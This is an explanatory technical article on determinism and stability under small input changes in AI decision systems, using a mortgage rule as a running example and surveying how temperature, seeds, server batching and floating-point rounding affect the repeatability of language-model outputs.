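# Determinism and stability under small input changes in AI decision systems, and how they are tested

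## Two properties of a decision system, shown on a loan rule

An AI decision system takes a description of a case and returns a choice that somebody then acts on, such as whether to approve a loan, treat a hospital patient now or later, or remove a post from a website. The system may be a few lines of hand-written code, a large language model (a neural network that generates text), or a combination of the two. It is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. It is stable under small input changes if rewording the case or adding an irrelevant detail does not change the choice. A system can have either property without the other, though they are easy to confuse because both mean that the system does not change its answer without good reason. A system that has both can still make bad decisions.

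### One rule, three ways to run it

Consider a mortgage rule, slightly adapted from a benchmark that *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) used to test whether hardship stories sway language models. The lender requires applicants to have a FICO score, the credit score most American lenders use, of at least 680, to spend no more than 40% of their income on debt, and to state an income within 5% of what their tax forms show. Someone applies with a score of 672, a debt ratio of 38.5% and verified income. The correct decision is to deny the loan, because the score is eight points too low. If the score were 700, the correct decision would be to approve it. Another rule bars the lender from considering stories of financial hardship, so including one in the covering letter would not change the correct decision in either case.

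The lender can run this rule as a program that looks up the score field, compares 672 with 680 and returns DENY. This is a small symbolic pipeline, meaning a program that decides by explicit rules, search or logical deduction rather than by learned weights. Someone still has to turn the written policy into code, and a language model can help with that. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts eligibility rules from legislation, each tagged to its source, and a separate module executes them.

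The lender can also give the whole file to a language model. Chun and Elkins tell the model that it is a loan underwriter, list the rules, supply the facts and ask for a decision. Other set-ups constrain the model much less. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), the model plays a credit evaluator and has to rate an application for $10,000 from 0 to 100. The applicant has a credit score of 680, an income of $50,000 and no recent defaults. The prompt contains no cut-off, so a bank would have to add one to turn the rating into a decision.

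In a hybrid system, a language model finds the score in the applicant's papers, and code compares it with 680. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) uses the same division for legal citations, with a model that parses the reference and a rule engine that formats it, and its account of the possible errors also applies to the loan. The code can't misapply the rule to the right number, provided that it covers the case, but the model can still pick out the wrong number. If the model misreads a smudged 672 as 762, or takes a co-signer's score, the code approves the loan, which is correct for the number it received. *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting* (2025) divides the model's work into two steps, identifying the entities (who is the applicant?) and extracting their properties (what is the score?). A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, then applies the rule.

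### The decision and the text around it

The coded rule returns one word, while a language model usually returns more. Chun and Elkins ask for a structured reply with four fields: the decision, the facts relied on, the material ignored and the rules cited. The lender acts only on the decision. Two denials may be worded differently, with one citing "FICO 672" and the other "credit score under the minimum", but the outcome for the applicant is the same.

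Repeated runs of real models show this pattern. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), the raw strings varied far more between runs than the answers extracted from them. According to the same paper, however, a change of format that a person would ignore may break a program that expects a particular field. The applicant may then not get a decision, even though only the text differed.

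Some designs do away with the text. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), a model decides mortgage applications while the software blocks every output except A for approve and B for deny. How outputs can be blocked, and what remains afterward, depends on how a language model produces an answer.

### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). Given the text so far, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks an end marker.

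In a four-word example from Jurafsky and Martin, logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it would pick the second most probable word about a third of the time. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. The software divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax, and dividing by a number below 1 widens the gaps between them. The top word's probability rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at temperature 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is what a setting of zero conventionally means.

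For the loan, suppose that the software permits only the tokens DENY and APPROVE. The probabilities then depend on nothing but the gap *d* between their two logits and the temperature *τ*:

P(DENY) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*/*τ*))

In an invented example, a model assigns a logit of 2.0 to DENY and 1.0 to APPROVE. At temperature 1 it denies with probability 0.73, so the same applicant with the same file would get a mortgage about 27 times in 100. The approval rate falls to 12 in 100 at temperature 0.5, and to less than 1 in 10,000 at 0.1.

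The draw comes from a generator that computes its numbers from a starting value, the seed. Suppose the generator returns 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. DENY covers the range up to 0.73, so the draw selects APPROVE. Rerunning the file with the same seed will give the same result as long as the logits are the same, though another seed might lead to DENY. Fixing the seed can therefore make output repeatable even at a high temperature, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that accepts a seed with each request for this purpose.

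Greedy decoding involves no random draw, and Jurafsky and Martin call it deterministic if the context and the model are identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, shows that calls to a shared server at temperature zero are not deterministic in practice, although Chun and Elkins treat temperature-zero calls as deterministic. The cause is that most servers lack batch invariance, which means that the numerical results for one request shift slightly with the number of other requests the machine processes alongside it.

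The order of the reply matters because the model computes each token from the text before it, including the tokens it has already produced. Chun and Elkins's format puts the decision first, so a stray word in the explanation cannot affect it. If the model reasons in prose before it decides, an early difference in wording can change the decision.

### One file run twice, and two versions of one file

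Testing determinism means running the same file many times. To test perturbation stability, a tester instead makes a small or meaning-preserving change to the input, called a perturbation, and checks whether the decision changes. Chun and Elkins add text to the 672 file, either a vivid account of housing insecurity and personal danger or a neutral passage of about the same length, for instance on a botanical garden. A stable system denies the loan in both cases. Changes to wording, field order or date format are also perturbations. *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* also uses perturbations, varying the applicant's race, gender, age, citizenship and education while keeping the finances the same.

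Some small changes should reverse the decision, such as raising the score from 672 to 700, which edits three characters, or from 679 to 680, which adds one point. Stability is therefore defined relative to a stated set of changes, and calling a system "stable" without naming that set tells the lender very little.

A deterministic model can still change its decision when a hardship story is added to the file. Greedy decoding chooses DENY if the DENY score minus the APPROVE score is above zero, and APPROVE if it is below. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the story moves this gap from 1 to −0.2. At temperature zero, on a server free of run-to-run noise, the model denies the plain file every time and approves the file with the story every time, so rerunning either file would not reveal the problem.

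All four combinations are possible. Here the perturbations are changes to the wording of the documents, with the applicant's finances held fixed.

| | Stable when the wording changes | Not stable when the wording changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | Code that compares the score field with 680. It never processes the letter, so no rewording of the letter can reach the decision. | A keyword rule that denies if the credit report contains "below the minimum" and otherwise approves. The same report always gives the same answer, but "short of the minimum" gets the loan through. |
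| **Not deterministic** | Code that approves scores of 680 and over, and gives applicants between 660 and 679 a one-in-ten chance by lottery. Reruns differ, but the odds do not depend on the wording. | A language model that decides from the whole file at temperature 1, with DENY and APPROVE nearly tied. Reruns differ, and a hardship story shifts the odds. |

Rerunning the lottery can change its decision, so stability has to mean that the probabilities stay the same when the wording changes, which is also how Chun and Elkins formally define it. If the lender records the seed and counts it as part of the input, the lottery becomes deterministic and moves up a row. The coded rule counts as stable only if the changes don't affect the field it uses. If someone types "six seventy-two" into that field, the program may well crash.

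The hybrid has no fixed cell because its comparison step is deterministic, but its extraction step has whatever noise and sensitivity the language model has. Much of that variation may not affect the decision, since the model can word its findings differently as long as it still extracts 672.

### Neither property is accuracy

A program that ignores the file and always returns DENY is deterministic, and it is stable under any set of input changes. It correctly denies the applicant with a score of 672 but wrongly denies the same applicant with a score of 700. Chun and Elkins's benchmark has three loan cases, and this program would get two of them right because they call for a denial, one for the low score and one for a debt ratio of 45.2%. It would wrongly deny the third applicant, who has a score of 695 and a debt ratio of 32.1%, on every run. This is why Chun and Elkins also run versions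 in which a fact relevant to the decision has changed. A model's unchanged decision after a hardship story is informative only if the same model changes its decision when the score rises to 700.

Language models show milder forms of this. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) reports a small check in which OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano applied a content-moderation policy to each message 100 times. For a given message and policy clause, the answers were usually all right or all wrong, and most messages had at least one clause that the model consistently got wrong. The check covers a single prompt, so it cannot show how common this is, but it does show that a model can give the same wrong answer in all 100 runs.

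Stability can mislead in the same way. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models to sort conditions by whether an automated verifier could check them, and then paraphrased the conditions. OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly changed its labels, largely because it gave nearly everything the same label. When the experimenters put the conditions in different templates instead, GPT-4o was the least stable model in the comparison.

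A model can also be accurate without being deterministic. A model that denies the 672 file with probability 0.95 is right 95 times in 100, which many lenders would call accurate, but it still approves some applicants for a mortgage on a rerun.

### Why engineers and auditors ask for them

Engineers in older fields treat variation between runs as a liability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys practice in aviation, nuclear power, the car industry and process control, and notes that the US aviation regulator requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. It lists consistency across runs and robustness to changed conditions as separate dimensions of reliability, both independent of how capable a system is. If a lender can replay a past decision (re-run it from its stored inputs, configuration and versions and get the same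 result), an auditor can examine the denial that the applicant actually received. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), on financial workflows, asserts that regulators demand proof that repeated runs give identical outputs, and treats a report of $1.05 million in place of $1.00 million as enough to require more work from auditors. *Confidently Wrong* bases auditability on a trail from each determination, through a rule, to the clause that authorises it. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a study of German hate-speech law, confines the language model to particular elements of the offence inside a fixed structure of rules, and its stated aim is to restore determinism and auditability. The appeal of perturbation stability is easier to explain to applicants, because two people with the same finances should get the same answer, however well or badly they write.

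## What counts as the same output, and how repeatability is measured

Anyone testing for determinism must first decide what counts as the same output. If a system denies the same loan application ten times in ten different wordings, it has made the same decision each time, even though the text differs. Researchers define "the same output" differently, which is one reason published figures for the repeatability of language models range from zero to 100%.

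### Levels of sameness

The strictest comparison covers every number the computer produces on the way to an answer. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls a system bitwise deterministic if its output and, implicitly, all its intermediate values match down to the last bit.

A slightly looser test compares token probabilities, to whatever precision the service reports. Suppose rounding changes the logit for DENY from 2.0 to 2.000001 while the logit for APPROVE stays at 1.0. The bits differ, but a service that reports four decimal places gives the probability of DENY as 0.7311 both times.

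Two runs can produce the same raw text even when their probabilities differ. For example, greedy decoding picks DENY whether its probability is 0.73 or 0.71. If the software samples with a new seed each time, identical probabilities can also produce different texts. The levels are therefore ordered from strict to loose only under greedy decoding or with a fixed seed.

The parsed answer is the part of a model's text that a program extracts. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, responded to the same prompt twice with different derivations of the same correct value, so the parsed answers matched even though the texts differed.

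A parsed answer can contain more than the decision, such as a rating, reasons or evidence, and these can change while the decision stays the same. If a bank approves every application rated 60 or higher, and a model rates an application 71 on one run and 74 on the next, the applicant is approved both times. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) had models judge whether documents about medical devices met a requirement and quote the passages they relied on. The judgment often stayed the same while the quoted passages changed. That may not matter to the device's manufacturer, but it matters to an auditor checking the evidence.

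The loosest level requires only that the odds of each output stay the same. The one-in-ten lottery for borderline loan applicants may give a different decision on a rerun and still have the same odds this month and next. Joshi and colleagues call this distributional reproducibility, meaning that the distribution of outputs stays stable across seeds, hardware and server load. They argue that it suits language models better than bitwise determinism, since a model computes a distribution over possible texts and a single fixed output hides the rest of it. They also define semantic stability, which requires the meaning or outcome to hold under repeated requests or small changes to the input. That definition covers both run-to-run noise and perturbation stability, so a test built on it cannot show whether noise or the input change altered a decision.

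### What counts as the input

The loan lottery is deterministic if both the file and the seed count as input. If the lender takes the seed from the computer's clock and counts only the file as input, the same program is not deterministic, and about one rerun in ten approves a borderline applicant. If the lender instead computes the seed from the text of the file, the file alone determines the decision, but adding a comma would change the seed and cause a new random draw.

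On a shared server, repeatability also depends on whether other people's requests count as part of the input. Joshi and colleagues point out that a server can be deterministic when the input is defined as the whole batch of requests it processes together, yet still give each user different answers to the same prompt. They take the user's point of view and expect identical outputs for identical prompts, whatever else is happening on the system.

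Sending a seed with a request may not be enough to make the output repeatable. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) repeated requests at temperature 1.0 with the same seed. A self-hosted server reproduced all 34 calls bit for bit, while a hosted service reproduced none of four. The hosted sample is very small, and the paper could not rule out that the service had silently discarded the seed.

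Temperature has the same problem, so a log of the requested settings doesn't show which settings applied. Eight of the fourteen services in Suzuki's test rejected a temperature of zero, and Google's four accepted the setting but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. According to DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, quoted in *Wrong and More Confident*, setting the temperature causes no error and has no effect. A setting meant to allow variation can also fail to produce it. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro produced identical sequences of actions in over 99% of runs at temperature 0.7, and variation appeared only after the researchers also lowered a second sampling setting.

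A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) sent its requests to "jev-latest", an alias for the current version of Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The paper's main runs did not log which version answered. In Suzuki's test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each of two days, but the label for one or two prompts differed between the days. The model name had not changed, and testing on only one day would have missed the difference.

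Hardware can also change the output. When Suzuki moved a document-checking pipeline from one model of graphics processor to another, 34 of 776 labels changed. A second machine with the new processor produced exactly the same results as the first machine with that processor, so the processor model caused the changes, not random variation. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) points to a factor that is harder to record, the amount of memory free when the server starts, which affects how the software groups requests.

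If all of this counted as input, almost any computer would be deterministic and the word would be of little use to a lender. Suzuki separates the inputs (the documents and the questions about them) from a recorded configuration, which includes the model weights, prompt template, software settings and type of processor. If both are fixed, the output must stay the same through restarts, reordering and changes in how many requests run at once. Server load is not part of the input, which seems right, since neither the lender nor the applicant controls it.

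### Measures of agreement

Different measures suit different levels.

| What has to match | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Bits or token probabilities | Share of repeated requests with identical values, or the average change in probability |
| Raw text | Number of unique outputs, share of cases with the same text in all N runs, or edit distance between pairs of texts |
| Parsed answer | Share of cases with the same answer in all N runs |
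| Decision | Flip rate between pairs of runs |
| Distribution | Difference in frequencies between two batches of runs |

The number of unique outputs is the easiest measure to compute. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* counted an average of 1.0 distinct action sequences per question for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B over five runs at temperature zero. An output with a stray comma adds as much to this count as one with a reversed conclusion. Edit distance measures how much two texts differ, as the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. It still doesn't distinguish a harmless edit from a serious one, since inserting "not" changes the text by only one word.

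For decisions, suppose that a system approves a particular case with probability 0.9, independently on each run. Two runs disagree if the first approves and the second denies, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, or if the reverse happens, which also has a probability of 0.09. The system therefore disagrees with itself in 18% of pairs of runs. For a yes-or-no decision with approval probability *p*:

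Flip rate between pairs = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

Agreement over all N runs = *p*^N + (1 − *p*)^N

At *p* = 0.9, ten runs all agree only 35% of the time. Testers could correctly describe this same system by reporting that 10% of runs depart from the usual decision, that 18% of pairs of runs disagree, or that 65% of ten-run tests contain a disagreement. Figures for total agreement over three, five and ten runs are not comparable, because total agreement can only fall as runs are added.

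When three runs each give a yes-or-no conclusion, the share of cases in which all three match can be converted into the chance that two runs disagree. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had AI research agents analyse the same financial data three times and reach such a conclusion each time. If the three conclusions do not all match, exactly two of the three pairs disagree. For agents built on a model called Terra, all three runs matched in 70% of cases, so the chance that two runs disagree is two-thirds of the remaining 30%, or 20%. The paper reports the same 20%, along with 12% and 15% for the other two frontier models.

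An average flip rate doesn't show how flips are distributed across cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models repeatedly compared answers to 29 questions at temperature 1.0, and both had average flip rates near 14%. A model could get that average by choosing the same answer 92% of the time in every case, or by choosing at random between two answers in 28% of cases and always choosing the same one in the rest. The data look more like the second pattern, since many questions never flipped while eight per model had flip rates above 20%. GPT-4.1-mini reached 56% on one question, which the paper describes as worse than a coin flip. But an even split over ten runs also gives 56%, because 25 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree.

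High agreement can also occur by chance. A system that ignores the file and denies at random 95% of the time agrees with itself in 90.5% of pairs of runs (0.95² + 0.05²). Fleiss' kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the difference by its maximum possible value, which gives the random system a score of zero. *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (2026) uses kappa this way, treating three runs of a model as if they were three human raters.

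Testers must also decide how to treat replies that contain no usable answer. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves them out, whereas Suzuki counts them as different from every other run. For a lender, Suzuki's choice is safer, because an applicant who gets a decision on Monday and an error message on Tuesday has received two different results.

The logical reasoning study also shows why a perturbation test needs repeat runs as a baseline. On one set of problems, GPT-5 gave matching answers to an original prompt and an equivalent version 85.7% of the time, and to repeat runs of the identical prompt 93.7% of the time. Run-to-run noise could therefore account for about six of the 14 percentage points of mismatch between the original and equivalent prompts.

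Distributional reproducibility takes the most runs to check. If a system approves a case 90% of the time in one month and 88% in the next, 100 runs in each month would not reliably detect the change, because the estimated difference has a standard error of about four points. Even for a single case, a few matching runs are weak evidence of repeatability. Suzuki calculates that after five identical runs, the chance that any given run departs from the usual answer could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

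### Measurements from 2023 to 2025

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, asked ChatGPT to solve 829 programming problems, five times each. They compared the text of the programs and the results the programs gave on tests. On a set of 165 competition problems, the average edit distance between programs was about 59 tokens at temperature 1 and 23 at temperature zero. For 76% of these problems at temperature 1, there was no test on which all five programs gave the same result. This was still true of 44% at temperature zero, a setting that many users then believed made the model deterministic.

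*Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* introduced the total agreement rate, the share of questions on which all N runs match, measured separately for raw text and parsed answers. The study tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature zero with a fixed seed. On a task about joke versions of band and film names, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on 95% of questions, but there was no question on which the raw text matched in all ten. On college mathematics, all ten answers matched on 50% of questions for GPT-4o and 7% for Mixtral, an open model.

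Overall scores also varied, by up to 15 percentage points between runs. The paper also calculates the range of scores that chance could produce. Mixtral would have scored 75% on college mathematics if one correct run in ten were enough to pass a question, and 3% if all ten had to be correct. Longer outputs tended to have lower agreement, both in the full text and in the answers. The figures for answers depend partly on the program that extracts them, which, according to the paper, contains many hard-coded rules.

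These models are now old, and the researchers could only speculate about what happened on the providers' servers. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, avoided that problem by using open models, most of which they ran themselves. They asked each question ten times at temperatures of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0, and called a model consistent on a question if at least nine of the ten answers matched. Small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were typically consistent on 50% to 80% of questions at low temperatures. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters were consistent on 87% to 99% of questions in a general knowledge test across all three temperatures.

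| Model | Temperature | Consistent on | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.3 | 79% of questions | 64.5% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1.0 | 50% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.3 | 98% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 94% | 80.5% |

The smaller Llama's consistency fell by 29 points between the lowest and highest temperatures, but its accuracy fell by only three. Across repetitions at the same temperature, its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 points. A benchmark score can thus be highly repeatable while individual answers, such as the decision on one applicant, keep changing, because the questions the model newly gets wrong roughly cancel those it newly gets right.

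The study is limited evidence about determinism for two reasons. The temperature was never zero, so much of the variation came from deliberate sampling. The standard of nine matches out of ten is also loose. Pinhanez and colleagues equate it with a model that gives the same answer 99% of the time, but a model that does so only 90% of the time would still pass on about 74% of questions.

### Hosted models in 2026

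By autumn 2026, several companies were selling decision models, which return a probability for each option in a single pass and write no text, so only the probabilities and the choice can differ between runs. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested five of them by sending the same 50 requests twice on 27 October, with caching off so that the service could not return a stored reply. Each request asked which of two answers was better.

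| Model | Same decision | Identical probabilities | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider 1.2 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| DReX-Max | 100% | 62% | 0.007 |
| Jev 1.14 | 100% | 36% | 0.014 |
| Mercury-Decide | 100% | 28% | 0.010 |
| d1-ultra | 96% | 0% | 0.039 |

Failed calls reduced d1-ultra's total to 47 pairs. Its probabilities never matched exactly and once moved by 0.111, yet its choice changed in only 4% of pairs. A small change in probability can change the choice only near the cut-off. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, an earlier version of Jev graded chemistry answers in five passes, and about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once. All of these changes occurred where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. If a lender approved loans only above a probability of 0.8, the unstable cases would presumably cluster around 0.8 instead.

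Fifty pairs are too few to establish that a model never changes its decision, because even with no disagreements among them, the true disagreement rate could still be almost 6%. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 13 decision models answered 1,273 questions three times. Four models chose the same answer every time, and the least consistent did so on 92.3% of questions. Jev chose the same answer on 98.1% of questions and gave identical probabilities on 44.6%. A model that changes about 2% of its answers would often show no changes on 50 questions, as Jev did in Subramanian's test.

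Suzuki's October 2026 test covers general-purpose models, including some of the strongest available. It sent each of 70 prompts, 12,000 to 500,000 characters long, to fourteen commercial services (seven models, each through two routes) five times a day on two days. The table shows how many prompts did not produce the same output in all five runs on the first day.

| Model and route | Label | Cited passages | Full output | Chance that two runs differ in label |
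|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 of 70 | 11 | 70 | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | 14 | 20 | 70 | 10.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 | 8.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 | 3.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Suzuki's server | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Over both days, twelve of the fourteen services changed at least one label. One prompt asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether a study of blood glucose meters had used enough devices and measurements. In five runs, it answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. Claude Haiku 4.5 varied much more through Anthropic's own service than through Amazon's, even with the same version and settings, so a model's name alone does not identify the system tested.

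The test measures what customers receive rather than noise at temperature zero, because most of the services rejected or ignored that setting. Only Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero without hidden reasoning. Suzuki works for the company that sells the pipeline in the bottom row, and nobody outside the company has reproduced its results.

The gap between hosted and self-run models does appear elsewhere. *Same Prompt, Different Answer*, a preprint from March 2026, reports 4,104 runs of eight models at temperature zero with fixed seeds. Hosted models reproduced their own outputs 22.1% of the time and locally run models 95.6%. According to Suzuki, the hosted figure counts only outputs that match character for character, and is an average over only the two models that completed every task. It therefore doesn't measure how often a decision changed.

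## Why language models vary at temperature zero, and how that is prevented

Much of the gap between hosted and self-run models at temperature zero comes from how servers do arithmetic. Computers round the numbers they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. On most servers, the order depends on how many requests are running at once. If two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the text may change with it.

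### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits of any number. It adds 4 to 1230, gets 1234 and rounds that to 1230. Adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 + 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240:

(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition, which computers use for numbers of widely varying size, is not associative, so the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the true total of zero.

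Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, so the three-digit example is fairly realistic. Chips usually carry more digits during a sum and round to BF16 afterward. This reduces the errors but doesn't eliminate them, and a model performs billions of additions for every token.

### Random thread order is rarely the cause

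Rounding explains why order matters, but not why the order would change from one run to the next. The usual explanation is that the graphics processor (GPU), the chip that runs most language models, works on many parts of a calculation in parallel, and the parts finish in an unpredictable order. If the chip adds up results as they arrive, the total will vary. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of this explanation.

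The account is correct for an operation called an atomic add, in which each core of the chip adds its result to a shared total as soon as it is ready. But Thinking Machines Lab points out that a model's forward pass, the calculation from the input text to the logits, normally contains no atomic adds. Programmers can avoid them with little loss of speed, for instance by dividing a sum into fixed pieces and combining the pieces in a fixed order. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, all the results matched to the last bit.

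Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, tested whole models on several types of NVIDIA GPU. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results as long as the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing each calculation, the software versions, the number format and the batch size stayed the same. Two cards of the same type, rented from different companies, also gave matching results. The exception was a group of models compressed to integers. One compressed version of Qwen 3 8B gave results that varied between runs with one kernel (a small program that carries out a single operation on the GPU) but not with another, and Cankaya found atomic adds in the source code of the first.

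Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) report another exception in *BlockLock*. They ran a single prompt repeatedly on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, with no other requests in the batch. The output text still varied with the default attention kernel, and the variation disappeared when they disabled that kernel. Thinking Machines Lab's statement that every kernel in the forward pass is deterministic is therefore too strong, though it seems to hold for most kernels in common use.

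### From server load to a different sum

A server processes requests in batches because this is much faster. To generate a token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory, and one read can serve every request in the batch. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave when they finish, so the batch size varies with traffic.

Batch size affects the order of addition because fast kernels are designed to keep the whole chip busy. An H100 has 132 cores. With 200 requests in the batch, the kernel can give each core entire sums to calculate. With two requests, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. In the three-digit example, one core working from left to right gets 1230. If a second core adds the two fours while the first holds 1230, the combined total is 1240. Kernels may also switch to different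 hardware instructions for small batches, and these add numbers in a different internal order.

Most kernels are thus deterministic but not batch-invariant. They always give the same results for the same batch, but if a customer sends the same request twice, the two copies will probably be processed in different batches. According to Thinking Machines Lab, servers that use other kinds of chip have the same problem.

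Some changes in batch size have no effect. Cankaya found that moving from four requests to five sometimes left the first request's results unchanged, and that batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. The content of the other requests never affected the results, but their length can. Qi and colleagues held the batch size fixed and changed the other requests, using ordinary software that pads every request to the length of the longest. Across five models and three types of GPU, only 53% of pairs of runs produced the same text.

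### How a rounding difference changes the text

Most rounding differences don't affect the text. Greedy decoding picks a different token only if rounding shifts the gap between the top two logits by more than the size of the gap. In the loan example, the gap was 1.0, so a shift of 0.06 would not change the denial. If the gap were 0.05, the same shift could change the denial to an approval.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap at 2.6 million points in generated text. The median gap ranged from 4 to 19 across models, which is far too wide for rounding to matter. But about 1% of the gaps were under 0.1, and about one in 10,000 was under 0.001. Running the same models on different types of GPU typically shifted the gap by 0.063.

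These figures allow a rough estimate of how often the text will change. For small values, the share of gaps narrower than *x* is about *ρx*, where *ρ* was between 0.06 and 0.17. Only a shift in one direction can reverse the choice, so the chance of a flip at any one token is about half the share of gaps smaller than the shift. If that chance is *p*, then for a text of *L* tokens:

P(at least one flip) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*

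If *ρ* is 0.1 and the shift is 0.063 everywhere, *p* is about 0.3%. A model that returns a single token would flip about three times in 1,000, while a model that writes 300 tokens would diverge at some point in 61% of cases. Cooper and colleagues made the same calculation with the full range of measured shifts, and their predictions were typically about 1.5 times the rates they observed. A lender who permits only the tokens APPROVE and DENY is therefore much less exposed to this noise than one whose model writes a page of reasoning before deciding, unless an unusual number of applicants are close calls.

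Qi and colleagues traced one flip to the 280th token, where one of the logits changed from 24.625 to 24.5 and reversed the order of the top two candidates. These are neighbouring values in BF16, so this was the smallest change the format can represent at that size.

After one token flips, the two outputs soon diverge. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Many of the outputs matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first mismatch, usually almost none of the remaining tokens matched at the same position.

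Thinking Machines Lab published the best-known demonstration in September 2025. The lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let it write 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

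Both are correct, so the first divergence was only a matter of wording, and the experiment can't show how often this noise changes a decision. Qi and colleagues offer a little evidence on that. They changed how the server batched 188 requests that require a model to choose a software function and fill in its inputs, and the model produced a different function call for two of them.

### Variation in the token probabilities

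In a study from January 2026, Fu and colleagues measured how much this noise changes token probabilities, including shifts too small to change which token is chosen. They ran four open models on three NVIDIA GPUs and one from Huawei, with 2, 4, 8 or 16 prompts in each batch. The test prompts were ten exam questions, and similar questions filled the rest of each batch. They repeated each configuration 50 times and recorded how much each candidate token's probability changed, stopping at the first point where the texts diverged.

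Probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, and those near 0 or 1 hardly at all. The logits varied by similar amounts throughout, so the difference comes from the softmax function. With two candidate tokens, a small change *δ* in the gap between their logits changes a probability *p* by approximately:

Change in probability = *p*(1 − *p*) × *δ*

A shift of 0.06 moves a probability of 0.5 by 1.5 percentage points, but one of 0.99 by only 0.06 points. The variation grew with batch size but was about the same across all four GPUs and four models. In a further test, it differed little between the versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million and 12 billion parameters. If that holds more widely, some models' answers are more repeatable than others' because they are shorter or involve fewer near-ties between possible next tokens, not because the models' arithmetic is less noisy.

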